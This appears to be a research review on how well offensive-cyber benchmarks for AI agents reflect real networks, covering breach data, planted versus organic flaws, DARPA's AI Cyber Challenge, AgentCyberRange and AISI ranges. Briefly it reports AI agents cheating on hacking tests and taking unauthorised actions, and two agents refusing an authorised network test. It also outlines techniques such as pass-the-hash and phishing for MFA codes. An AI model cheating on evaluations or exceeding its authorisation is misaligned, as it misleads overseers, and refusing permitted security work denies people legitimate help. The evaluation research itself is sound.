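This affects any attempt to correct a test score for the mix effect. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of software vulnerabilities and 20% of password weaknesses, and ignore every other type. If the two types are weighted 20 to 22, its corrected score is 0.49. The newer ratio of 31 to 13 raises the score to 0.62, even though the agent and the difficulty of each type are the same.

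In Rapid7's own investigations, by contrast, valid accounts without MFA were the most common way in, accounting for 43.9% of cases in 2025 (Rapid7, 2026). Rapid7's data come from organisations that call on its investigators, whereas Verizon combines many sources. The two also define their categories differently, so both figures could be right.

Neither source measures how common a weakness is, because a weakness is counted only if an intruder looks for it and uses it successfully, and somebody then notices the break-in. Suppose 80 organisations have a careless setting and intruders exploit it at 10% of them, while 40 have an unpatched program and intruders exploit it at 50%. The setting leads to eight breaches and the program to 20, so the program accounts for 71% of the breaches although the setting is twice as common. Intrusions with a valid password may be especially likely to go unnoticed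 and so be missing from the count.

The figures also cover only how intruders first get in. An intruder who got in through a vulnerable web server might do everything else with stolen passwords and excessive permissions, as CISA's team largely did in the exercise described earlier. A test of whole intrusions would therefore need one set of weights for getting in and another for moving around afterwards.

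Some weaknesses lie outside the network. Another company, such as a supplier, played a part in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes a market in which criminals steal passwords with malicious software and sell them to ransomware gangs. Among ransomware victims with an earlier password leak, half had the leak within 95 days of the attack. Practice machines don't usually have suppliers, and their passwords aren't sold on this market.

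### How long weaknesses last

CISA keeps a catalogue of *known exploited vulnerabilities*, flaws that intruders have used in real attacks. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The study covered 13,000 organisations, according to Help Net Security.

The 26% fix rate and the 43-day median can't both apply to exactly the same set of flaws, because if only 26% were ever fixed, more than half would still be open after 43 days. The median may cover only flaws that organisations did fix, or it may count each affected machine separately. It therefore doesn't show that half of all such flaws are fixed within six weeks.

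TechTarget reports a median of 16 known exploited vulnerabilities per organisation in 2025, compared with 11 in 2024. If an organisation with 16 fully fixed 26% of them, about 12 would remain open on at least one machine. That count covers the whole organisation, which might have thousands of machines, while Metasploitable 2 is a single machine with nearly as many weaknesses.

Intruders often start exploiting a flaw well before organisations finish patching it. In Rapid7's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to its entry in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. Rapid7 and Verizon may measure from different starting points, but the gap between those 5 days and Verizon's 43 days for patching is large. An agent that attacked a live network soon after a flaw became public might find many more vulnerable machines than it would a few months later.

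Careless settings can last longer. Verizon looked at the cloud accounts of companies that supply services to others and found that fixing half of the weak passwords and permission misconfigurations took almost eight months. Half of the problems with multi-factor authentication were gone within a month, but only 23% of the companies fixed all of theirs.

These MFA figures are compatible because a company with many accounts lacking MFA can fix nearly all of them and still miss one, which may be all an intruder needs. For example, if a company has 20 such accounts and fixes each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the probability that it fixes all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

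Some flaws remain unpatched for much longer than any of these medians. In 2023, NSA and CISA teams still frequently found Windows machines without important security updates from 2017 and even 2008. Benchmarks limited to flaws disclosed after a model's training leave out such old weaknesses, as Happe and Cito point out.

There is some evidence of improvement. ExecutiveGov (2025), a news site about the US government, reports CISA figures showing that critical infrastructure organisations have had fewer known exploited vulnerabilities on internet-facing machines since 2022. The average number of misconfigurations in their web encryption also fell, from 3.8 to 2.5. Verizon's figures suggest the opposite, but they cover a later period and many other organisations. An organisation might also patch its internet-facing machines but neglect those inside its network.

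### Comparing the two inventories

The table compares typical practice environments with the networks in these surveys. Both columns have exceptions. For example, Game of Active Directory resembles a real Windows network more than most practice machines do.

| | Practice machines and ranges | Real networks |
|---|---|---|
| Type of weakness | Mostly flawed web pages, known software flaws, guessable passwords and faulty permissions | The same types, plus phishing, leaked passwords, forgotten accounts and suppliers' mistakes |
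| Density | From one to ten or more on a single machine | A median of 16 known exploited vulnerabilities per organisation, and an unknown number of other weaknesses |
| Age | Fixed when the builder finishes the machine | From days to more than 15 years, changing as staff patch old flaws and new ones appear |
| Dependence on other settings | Low for side-by-side weaknesses, but planned in advance for chains | Often high and unplanned, as with a printer that stores a powerful account |
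| Partial defences | Usually none, or one obstacle the builder has made sure an intruder can pass | MFA on some accounts, barriers around some machines, monitoring in some places |
| Dead ends | Few, unless the builder adds decoys | Most machines, and many weaknesses that lead nowhere useful |

Partial defences are probably the hardest part of a real network to reproduce. In one assessment, a team knew a user's password, but MFA blocked the login. The team phoned the user, pretended to be from the IT department and asked for the code, which the user supplied. A builder who plants the password without MFA makes this weakness too easy to exploit, while one who adds MFA but no user to phone makes it impossible.

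Happe and Cito add that exploits don't always work the first time. An attack on EternalBlue, a well-known Windows flaw, can crash the target, which may then be unavailable for later steps. Some attacks also work only if an employee or a scheduled job connects to a particular machine while the intruder is waiting, which never happens in a range with no background activity.

### One weakness in two places

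A reused administrator password shows how these differences combine. The third range in CAIBench requires reusing credentials, logging in remotely and raising the user's privileges. Someone building a similar practice machine might put a password in a website's settings file and use the same password for the machine's administrator account. An agent that reads the file and tries the password gets in. The password always works, and there is only one machine to try it on.

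In a real organisation, the password is more likely to be reused because the IT department sets up one computer and copies its disk to 200 others, giving them all the same local administrator password. Windows stores a *hash* of this password, a scrambled form that can't be directly reversed. But an intruder who takes over one computer can sometimes log in to others with the hash itself, a technique called *pass-the-hash*.

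The copied password may not get the intruder into other computers. The organisation may have given some of them new passwords, perhaps with a Microsoft tool that sets a different random one on each machine. Network barriers may stop office computers from connecting to each other, and Windows may refuse remote logins from local accounts. Even a successful login might reveal nothing of interest. The best outcome for the intruder is to reach a computer where an administrator of the whole Windows network is logged in, because the intruder may be able to steal that account's credentials.

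Suppose the IT department has changed the password on 140 of the 200 computers, and the intruder can reach 40% of the other 60, or 24 computers. If each has a 10% chance of having a network administrator logged in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%. If the department had missed only five computers, the intruder could reach two and the chance would fall to 19%. The organisation has the same weakness in both cases, so a survey that recorded only whether it reused passwords would give the same result for both.

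Trying more computers also creates more risk. If every login had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, trying all 24 would have about a 71% chance of setting off at least one. An agent on the practice machine never has to decide which computer to try first or when to stop. The real network is easier in one way, though, since any one of several computers may be good enough. A high success rate on the practice machine mainly shows that the agent will try a password in a second place.

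### Drawing weaknesses at random

Building every test machine by hand is slow, and the solution to each one may soon be public. Range generators deal with this by choosing weaknesses automatically. SecGen, which Cliffe Schreuders and colleagues developed at Leeds Beckett University, starts with the tester's description of a machine, which might specify one weakness that lets an intruder in over the network and another that gives root access. It then picks suitable components at random from a library, fills in details such as user names and passwords, and builds the machine.

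ALPACA, from Joshua Eckroth and colleagues at Stetson University, places more emphasis on how weaknesses fit together. Its library lists what an intruder needs in order to exploit each weakness and what the intruder gains from it. For example, a flawed web page might require only network access and let the intruder read files. A password stored in a file requires that ability and lets the intruder log in. The program searches for combinations of weaknesses that lead from the chosen starting point to the goal, and it may find several routes through the same machine.

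Randomising test machines makes memorised solutions less useful. If a library has three ways to get in, four ways to obtain a password and five ways to become root, a generator can combine them into 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 different machines. A walkthrough for one won't solve most of the others. For existing tests, Happe and Cito recommend a simpler change: varying the user names, machine names, passwords and file paths each time.

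The 60 machines still contain only 12 different weaknesses, so an agent that had practised on all 12 could solve every machine without encountering anything new. Randomness lets the tester average over many layouts, so the score depends less on one lucky or unlucky layout. But it can't add a kind of weakness missing from the library, such as the old remote-management server that Lin and colleagues' agent broke into on the university network.

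Random draws can also spread weaknesses too evenly across machines. Suppose a generator gives each of 100 machines a 10% chance of an old program and, separately, a 10% chance of a default password. On average, one machine will have both. In a real network, the same neglect could cause both. If ten of the machines were neglected and had an 80% chance of each weakness, while the other 90 had a 2.2% chance, each weakness would be about as common overall, but between six and seven machines would have both on average. An intruder who needed both would then have over six times as many targets.

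A generator could imitate this by sampling the causes of weaknesses first. It might assign some machines to a careless administrator, leave a few former employees' accounts open, and simulate several years of missed updates. Language models could make these histories easier to write. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* mentions one system that already uses them to turn plain-language descriptions into range configurations. But the tester would still have to decide how often administrators forget an account or miss an update, and how often those mistakes occur on the same machine. Breach reports and assessment summaries give only overall shares, which aren't enough to set those rates.

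## AI systems tested on planted and accidental flaws side by side

A few tests have used both planted and accidental flaws to test the same AI systems, sometimes in the same programs. Because the systems are the same, differences in their ability can't explain a gap between the scores on planted and accidental flaws. But the planted flaws may differ from the accidental ones in type or in how deeply they are buried, and the systems may get more help with one kind than the other.

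### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest of these tests was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 challenges. Each challenge was a copy of a real project, such as the file-transfer program curl or the network analyser Wireshark. In some challenges the systems had to search the whole project, while in others they had to find any flaws that a given batch of changes had introduced.

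To prove it had found a flaw, a system submitted an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. The input had to pass through a *harness*, a small program that feeds data to one part of the project. The organisers based the challenges on Google's OSS-Fuzz, which supplied many of these harnesses.

Cen Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, analysed the final using the organisers' records. Several of them work for Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers, and another, Taesoo Kim, led the winning team. They report that the organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, basing new flaws on old published ones so that they would not be in language models' training data. A few were accidental flaws that the organisers had discovered while preparing the contest or had taken from unreported OSS-Fuzz results. DARPA's "synthetic" flaws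 therefore include some accidental ones, which count as planted only because the organisers knew about them.

At least one planted flaw may have been more familiar to the models than the organisers wanted. It was in a 2013 version of Log4j, a Java logging library, and let an attacker inject expressions for the library to evaluate. The same type of weakness caused Log4Shell, a well-known Log4j vulnerability disclosed in 2021. A model trained on text about Log4Shell could have recognised the planted flaw without having seen it before.

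Some of the planted flaws also looked planted. At least three were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in a hacking competition, which a system could fix simply by deleting them. Five others, in the network program shadowsocks-libev, were the same mistake repeated across one large function. Some systems recognised the pattern and fixed all five together, including ones they had not managed to trigger.

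The size of a batch of changes was another clue to whether it contained a planted flaw. Batches with a planted flaw had between 163 and 1,407 changed lines, while those without one had from about 3,200 to more than a million. A system could have used size alone to decide which batches to search, although Cen Zhang and colleagues don't report that any did.

Planting made other flaws artificially hard to find. Two in curl could be triggered only by an input that had gone through transformations such as encryption, and no system found either. A programmer could accidentally leave a flaw behind an encryption step, but here the transformations served to make the flaws harder to find.

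### Why the totals differ

DARPA's accounts agree that the finalists together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43, but disagree on how many were planted. Slides by programme manager Andrew Carney, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give a total of 70, which makes the detection rate 77%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) also gave 70 originally, but an editor's note corrects this to 63 after a review by the competition's administrator, which raises the rate to 86%. DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025) still gave 70 in late September.

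The editor's note doesn't explain what happened to the other seven flaws, but they were most likely in challenges that didn't count. Five of the 53 challenges came without a harness from the organisers and went unscored, and Cen Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted flaws in the remaining 48. If the five unscored challenges held seven more, both totals are right for what they cover, though neither DARPA nor Cen Zhang and colleagues confirm this. The lower total is better for judging ability, since the systems couldn't earn points for finding flaws in the unscored challenges.

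DARPA's article also incorrectly states that the systems patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified. They patched 43 flaws, which is 80% of the 54 planted flaws they found and 68% of all 63 that were planted.

In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 of 59 planted flaws, or 37%. The rise to 86% in the final may overstate how much the systems improved, because some of the final's flaws were deliberately easy. For example, the organisers meant most of the flaws in Wireshark to test whether systems could repair flaws and recognise duplicates, so they did not try to make these flaws hard to find.

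To see how many of the final's flaws were easy to find, Cen Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary set of fuzzers for up to six hours on each harness that led to a planted flaw, repeating the experiment three times. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws (54%), including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed. Many of these required an input in a complicated format, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF with an embedded form, which a language model can often construct after reading the code.

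The contest systems also missed flaws for reasons unrelated to their ability to find them. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through the final. Another system exhausted its resources after producing more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw. Wireshark's harnesses were so large that building them could fill a machine's disk. These failures affect the pooled figure of 54 less than any single team's score, because one team could find a flaw that another team's system missed.

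### How many organic flaws were left?

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, by DARPA's count, six in C and 12 in Java. Every finalist found at least one. Tyler Nighswander, whose team, Theori, came third, says in DARPA's podcast that his team had been fairly confident of solving the planted problems but was surprised to find genuine flaws that the projects' maintainers didn't know about. Systems built to find planted flaws can therefore find organic ones too, but it is harder to determine what share of the organic flaws they found.

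Error seeding is meant for this situation. With DARPA's original total of 70 planted flaws, the estimated number of organic flaws is 18 × 70/54, or about 23, so the systems would have missed about five. With the corrected total of 63, the estimate is 21. Cen Zhang and colleagues count 25 organic flaws found instead of 18, perhaps because the first figure came out while maintainers were still reviewing reports. Using 25 raises the estimate to about 29 with the corrected total, or 32 with the original. These estimates imply that the systems missed between three and seven organic flaws.

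DARPA says the systems analysed 54 million lines of code, a figure that probably counts the same code several times. By the sizes that Cen Zhang and colleagues give, the 24 projects in the scored challenges total about 9.6 million lines, or about 43 million if each project is counted once per challenge. Most of the difference comes from Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines and was used in seven challenges. Even counting only distinct lines, an estimate of 23 organic flaws would mean just one for every 400,000 or so, compared with one for every 2.3 million using DARPA's figure.

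The organic flaws were also unevenly spread. Thirteen of the 25 were in PDFBox and POI, two Java libraries for reading documents, which have about 600,000 lines of code between them. At that rate per line, all 24 projects together would have about 200. Document libraries may well have more of these flaws than other software, so 200 is not a reliable estimate either, and the contest's results leave the true total very uncertain.

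The seeding estimate depends on the assumption that the systems find planted and organic flaws equally easily, which is doubtful for several reasons. The organisers had a triggering input for every planted flaw, so every one was reachable through a harness. An organic flaw might be in code that no harness reaches, or might expose private data without causing a crash. Nearly half of the planted flaws (30 of 63) were in small batches of changes, which narrowed where the systems had to look. In projects that OSS-Fuzz had already been testing, the organic flaws were ones that earlier fuzzing had missed.

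Leaving out the 34 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzers could find corrects one of these problems. The systems found 22 of the 29 harder flaws that remain, or 76%. This barely changes the estimate, which becomes 18 × 29/22, or about 24. But 15 of those 22 flaws were in small batches of changes, so the systems still had help that they lacked with most organic flaws.

If the systems found only one in ten of the organic flaws, the software contained 180 of them, and the contest results would be the same. The estimate of 23 is best understood as the number of organic flaws if all were as easy to find as the planted ones, so it is not good evidence that the software was nearly clean.

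The contest's data might support a better estimate. Seven teams searched the same code, so researchers could compare which organic flaws each team found, as in the version of error seeding that uses two independent testers. This estimate would not depend on how the organisers planted flaws, but it would also be too low, because most of the systems used similar fuzzers and language models and would probably find and miss the same flaws.

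Not all the organic flaws were serious. At least ten of the 15 in Java made the program run out of memory or of space for nested function calls. Such flaws may let an attacker crash a service, but usually not take it over. Counting them alongside a planted flaw that lets an attacker run commands exaggerates how useful the organic discoveries would be to an intruder.

Repairs can be compared more directly, because the number of flaws found is known for both kinds. The systems repaired 80% of the planted flaws they found. For organic flaws, DARPA's figures show 11 patches for 18 flaws, or 61%, while Cen Zhang and colleagues count 12 of 25, or 48%. Although this overall rate is lower, the organic flaws in Java may have been no harder to repair than the planted ones, since according to Carney's slides all 11 patches were for Java programs and none were for the six flaws in C. The numbers are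 small, and for three of the 11 patches the systems had no input that triggered the flaw.

### AgentCyberRange

The AI Cyber Challenge gave its systems source code, which an intruder may not have. In AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, agents had to attack running web applications from outside. The researchers planted 36 flaws across 11 of the 15 applications, and all 15 had at least one of the 74 naturally occurring flaws.

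Liu and colleagues created a flaw in WordPress by removing a safeguard. An agent can exploit it by trying a file path containing "../", which refers to the folder above. Any competent agent knows this trick, so most of the difficulty is in reaching the vulnerable function. The researchers added this and other flaws to test exploration, and put them behind ordinary sequences of actions in the application.

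The tests covered six combinations of agent and model, each with three levels of help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using the company's Codex agent, did best. The table gives its average success rates over three attempts in the web applications and in the eight ranges, where agents had to spread from machine to machine.

| Help | Information about web applications | Web flaws exploited | Information about ranges | Range targets compromised |
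|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | The application's address | 16.1% | The entry points | 31.7% |
| More | Also which pages are vulnerable | 32.1% | Also the network's layout | 32.5% |
| Most | Also the type of each flaw | 33.0% | Also specific CVEs and other weaknesses | 46.3% |

In the web applications, telling GPT-5.5 where the flaws were doubled its score, while telling it their type made almost no difference. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the vulnerable page. In the ranges, a map of the network hardly helped, but specific information about weaknesses did.

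The number of steps needed to reach a flaw also mattered. Liu and colleagues define a flaw's depth as the number of interactions needed to get from the application's first page to the vulnerable one. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws at depth two and 11% of those at depth six. Web scanners have long had the same problem, because a scanner can't test a page it hasn't reached.

Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for planted and organic flaws in either the main text or the appendix, and the overall score reveals very little about the difference. GPT-5.5 exploited 31 of the 110 flaws at least once in three attempts without hints. Those 31 could be any mix of the two types, from all organic (42% of the organic flaws) to all planted (86% of the planted flaws), though neither extreme is likely.

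Even separate results for planted and organic flaws could mislead, because the researchers put the planted flaws where agents would have to explore to find them. Suppose 30 of the 36 planted flaws were at depth six and the rest at depth two, while 24 of the 74 organic ones were at depth six and 50 at depth two. If an agent detected 35% of the flaws at depth two and 11% at depth six, whatever their origin, it would detect 15% of the planted flaws and 27% of the organic ones. The planted flaws would look much harder only because they were deeper. A fair comparison would need to match flaws by depth, and preferably by type as well.

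The prompts also gave agents some help. Liu and colleagues' prompt for the web applications says the site may contain "artificially created vulnerabilities", alongside zero-days and one-days. In the ranges, where most machines were decoys, the prompt told agents not to divide effort equally between decoys and other entry points. Agents still wasted many steps on machines with no usable weakness and repeatedly set off *honeypots*, services meant to attract and expose intruders.

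One attack that no agent completed combined the two kinds of weakness. The agent had to break into Confluence, a program for running internal wikis, through a known vulnerability caused by an accidental programming mistake. It then had to search the wiki for a password that the testers had left there for GitLab, where the organisation kept its source code, and read the code of another application to find a way into that. The agents got into Confluence but didn't search it systematically for the password. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for penetration testing, failed in the same way. This is only one case, but it suggests that an agent can exploit a software flaw and still miss a carelessly stored password, even one that was planted.

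Agents earned no credit for flaws they found outside the answer key. These included the zero-day in ComfyUI and some published flaws in the old application versions that Liu and colleagues had installed. The researchers don't report how many unlisted flaws of either kind the agents found, so nobody can use error seeding to estimate how many the 15 applications contained.

### When the artificial flaws were harder

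*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* describes giving 14 language models one attempt to fix each vulnerable Java function, some with real flaws and others with Garg and colleagues' artificial ones. Every model repaired a larger share of the real flaws. Mixtral 8x7B (listed in the study as Mistral 8x7B), for example, repaired 47% of the real flaws and 17% of the artificial ones. Of the 15 real flaws, 8 (53%) were repaired by at least one model, compared with only 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24%).

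The 41 artificial flaws weren't independent tests, because each was a variant of one of the 15 real flaws, and some real flaws had many more variants than others. One had ten and another had seven, and no model repaired either of those two flaws or any of their 17 variants. Among the rest, the models repaired 8 of 13 real flaws (62%) and 10 of 24 artificial ones (42%). The artificial flaws still look harder, but with groups this small, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

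The researchers suggest that the models had trouble generalising beyond patterns they already knew. The models may have memorised some fixes, because most of the real flaws have CVE numbers from between 2013 and 2019, and both the flaws and their official patches could have been in the training data. For CVE-2013-5960, a flaw in an encryption library, every model produced exactly the same two-line change as the official patch. But the patch switches to a more secure encryption mode and a longer check against tampering, which are both standard advice, so a model could have produced it without having memorised this particular fix.

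The models also failed to repair some flaws whose public fixes they may have remembered. CVE-2017-5662 let an image file make a program read private files from the computer it was running on. The full repair required changing a setting in the code and upgrading a library in a separate file. The models received only the vulnerable function, and most changed the setting but not the library.

The artificial flaws may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to memory. In CVE-2018-1000850, a function that builds web addresses didn't check whether the finished address led to a forbidden folder. A model could repair it by adding a check. The artificial version already had a check, but it examined the name of a piece of the address instead of the finished address, and a model had to notice that mistake in code that looked right. Even someone who had never seen the original flaw might find the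 artificial version harder. A model that remembered the official fix might also be misled, because the artificial version looked so much like that fix.

The models were also fairly old, had a single attempt and no tools, and were repairing flaws, not exploiting them. The study is a reason to doubt that artificial flaws are always easier, but it provides little evidence of how much harder they would be for today's agents to attack.

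### Separating memory from skill

Memorisation matters in these comparisons because public information about accidental flaws is uneven. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found public exploit code within a year for only 4.2% of 75,807 CVEs, so a model usually has no published attack to remember. But some testers, including Gioacchini and colleagues, choose flaws from the small group with published attacks. Their benchmarks therefore contain an unusually large share of flaws that a model might have memorised.

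Lee and colleagues' selection shows how small a share of all CVEs a benchmark can cover. They started with 38,201 published vulnerabilities, found enough documentation for 4,836, narrowed these to 898 that a memory-checking tool could detect, and reproduced 200. They also had to check the bug reports meant for the agents, because some included the official patch, which an agent could have copied without remembering anything from training.

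The best agents in SEC-bench wrote an input that triggered the flaw in 18.0% of the tasks and repaired the flaw in 34.0%. These figures for real CVEs aren't directly comparable with the 86% of planted flaws found in the AI Cyber Challenge, so they don't show that planted flaws are far easier. The 86% combines the results of seven specially built systems, each with up to $135,000 to spend on computing and language models, while the SEC-bench figures are for single agents designed for general programming. The tasks also differed, since SEC-bench gave agents a description of each flaw.

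Researchers can look for memorisation by comparing a model's success on flaws published before its training data ends with its success on flaws published afterwards. Suppose a model exploits 40% of the earlier flaws and 25% of the later ones. The difference could be due to memory, but the later flaws might just be harder. Running the same test on a second model, whose more recent training data covers both groups, helps to separate these explanations. If it exploits 50% of the earlier flaws and 47% of the later ones, the later flaws are only slightly harder. On that reasoning, difficulty accounts for about 3 points of the first model's 15-point gap, and memory for the other 12.

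This calculation assumes that the later flaws are harder by the same amount for both models. It can also fail if information about a flaw became available before or after the publication date. A fix may appear in a project's public code months before the CVE does. Some of Liu and colleagues' one-days were the opposite case. The team had reported them as zero-days and included them only after the developers fixed them. They still had no public exploit material, so a model couldn't have learned the attack from a walkthrough even if the flaw was no longer secret.

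Another way to check for memorisation is to rewrite everything in a task except the flaw. If a model solves the original 60% of the time and the rewritten versions 40% of the time, it was probably relying on something it remembered about the original. Several rewritten versions are better than one, because any single rewrite might accidentally make the task harder. For example, an attack that needs a 200-byte message may stop working if a longer variable name pushes a data field beyond that length.

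Moving a known flaw into another program is a tougher test. A model can't rely on its memory of the program, but it can still use what it knows about that type of mistake, as an intruder could. The AI Cyber Challenge came close to this, because its organisers wrote new flaws by hand, modelled on old ones. The systems' high detection rate suggests that they could find a flaw without having seen it before. It doesn't show that memory was useless, because the systems may have recognised the old flaws that inspired the new ones, and many of the planted flaws were easy enough for a fuzzer to find without any memory of past flaws.

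### What each comparison holds constant

Rewriting a task can keep its difficulty nearly constant, but this tests whether the AI system has memorized the task and doesn't change whether the flaw was planted or accidental. The comparisons between planted and accidental flaws all leave some other difference uncontrolled.

| Comparison | The same for both kinds of flaw | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge | Systems and many of the programs | Planted flaws had known triggers and often a hint about location |
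| Repairing flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge | Systems and many of the programs | Mix of flaw types |
| Web applications in AgentCyberRange | Agents, step limit, most of the applications | Purpose of placement, and possibly depth and type |
| The one-shot patching study | Models, instructions, the test that each flaw fails | Artificial versions contain a broken safeguard, and some flaws have many variants |
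| AutoPenBench | Agents | Programs, type of weakness, number of steps, public exploits |

AutoPenBench, from 2024, is one of the earliest benchmarks with both artificial tasks and tasks based on CVEs, but it controls the least for other differences between the two kinds of task. An agent that is good at using Metasploit might find the CVE tasks easier, while one that struggles to configure it might solve only artificial tasks, such as guessing a weak password. The difference between the two scores would then depend more on the agent's skill with Metasploit than on where the flaws came from.

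Human help could also reverse the order of the two scores, even with the same flaws and the same model. If a person tells the agent which service to attack and which exploit to load, a CVE task may only require filling in an address. A person can't simplify password guessing nearly as much.

The patching study comes closest to a controlled comparison, because each artificial flaw is in the same function as a real one and makes the same test fail. Researchers could run a similar comparison for intrusion by pairing each accidental flaw in a web application with a planted one of the same type, at the same depth and with equally little public information. They would also have to keep the agent from knowing which flaws were planted. They could start with the AgentCyberRange data by comparing the planted and accidental flaws that already match.

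## AI agents on built ranges and on live networks

The side-by-side comparisons mostly tested AI systems on one program at a time, but an intruder usually has to cross a network. Testers have measured how well agents do this on built ranges, where somebody planted a route to the goal, and occasionally on networks where nobody planted anything. The best results on ranges come from models released in 2026, while the largest test on a live network used models from 2025, so the gap between those scores doesn't isolate the effect of planting vulnerabilities.

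### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built the best-known range, The Last Ones. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnets, or separate sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

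AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes its ranges as expert-built networks whose vulnerabilities form sequential chains. AISI's short reports on the results don't list those vulnerabilities. The chaining affects the score because one obstacle can keep an agent from reaching all the later steps.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks, by a new Anthropic model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covered a newer version of that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed the range once.

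| Model | Date of report | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |

The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged about 18 steps in the other seven.

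Over a long chain of steps, small differences in reliability become large differences in the completion rate. If every step were equally difficult, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each one to finish 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% to finish 60%. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the completion rate. If a model finishes three of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. More attempts would narrow that interval but would still test the model on only one network.

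When an attack is a chain of steps, failing an early step can hide how well an agent would do at later ones. This happened in AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so AISI couldn't tell how well it would have attacked the industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

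The same problem affects comparisons between models. GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download and run), kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that it may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to sustain a long plan.

AISI also says its ranges are easier than many real networks because they have no active defenders, lack common defensive tools, and don't penalize an agent for setting off alarms. The agent also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access, and drew no conclusion about well-defended ones.

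AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that point, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score. Cheating can also raise scores. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. AISI has also run seven models on an existing range and a new one, for a total of 122 runs, but it reported that exercise because the agents took unauthorised actions, which the next section covers.

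### Are passive targets nearly used up?

A range can no longer be used to rank the best models once they nearly always complete it. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that tests on passive targets are close to this point. They reached this view by repeating an earlier RAND experiment.

The experiment used *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the attacker must retrieve a hidden text from a vulnerable system. In the earlier version, people had up to eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025, but they almost never solved the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running models from early 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge,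 and its supervisors stepped in only when a process hung.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. AISI reached a similar conclusion in April and plans to add monitoring and incident response to its ranges.

But a passive target can still be hard. GPT-5.5 compromised only 31.7% of the targets in AgentCyberRange, where most machines are decoys and only selected ranges have a simulated defender. Testers could keep making passive ranges harder for some time by adding machines, dead ends and longer searches, but this wouldn't test whether an agent can avoid detection.

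Sperisen and colleagues also think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems now, or will be able to very soon. Their experiment supports this only in part. It shows that an unskilled person can get an agent to exploit a weakness that a tester has made sure is present. On a real network, the agent would also have to find which machines were unpatched and what it could gain from them.

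One model in the experiment used progress that a different model had left on a target. Intruders could do the same on a real network after an incomplete clean-up, much as CISA's team used a web shell apparently left by an earlier tester. In a comparison of models, however, leftover progress is a flaw in the test because it gave the second model an easier target than the first.

### A university network with nothing planted

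Lin and colleagues told the participants in their test that they had neither added nor removed any machines. The university computer science network had 12 subnets, seven open to the internet and five that required a private connection. Most of its roughly 8,000 machines ran Unix-like systems, but it also had internet-of-things devices and a few Windows computers. The university scanned the network for known vulnerabilities every month and set deadlines for fixing them.

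Ten professionals each received $2,000, a prepared computer and an account with a student's permissions. They had four days of access and up to ten hours of active work. The AI agents used the same kind of computer and had instructions to find, exploit and record every vulnerability they could.

Three of the six existing agent set-ups found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance. OpenAI's Codex finished in under 20 minutes. CyAgent, which the researchers ran once with GPT-5 and once with Claude Sonnet 4, finished in just under two hours.

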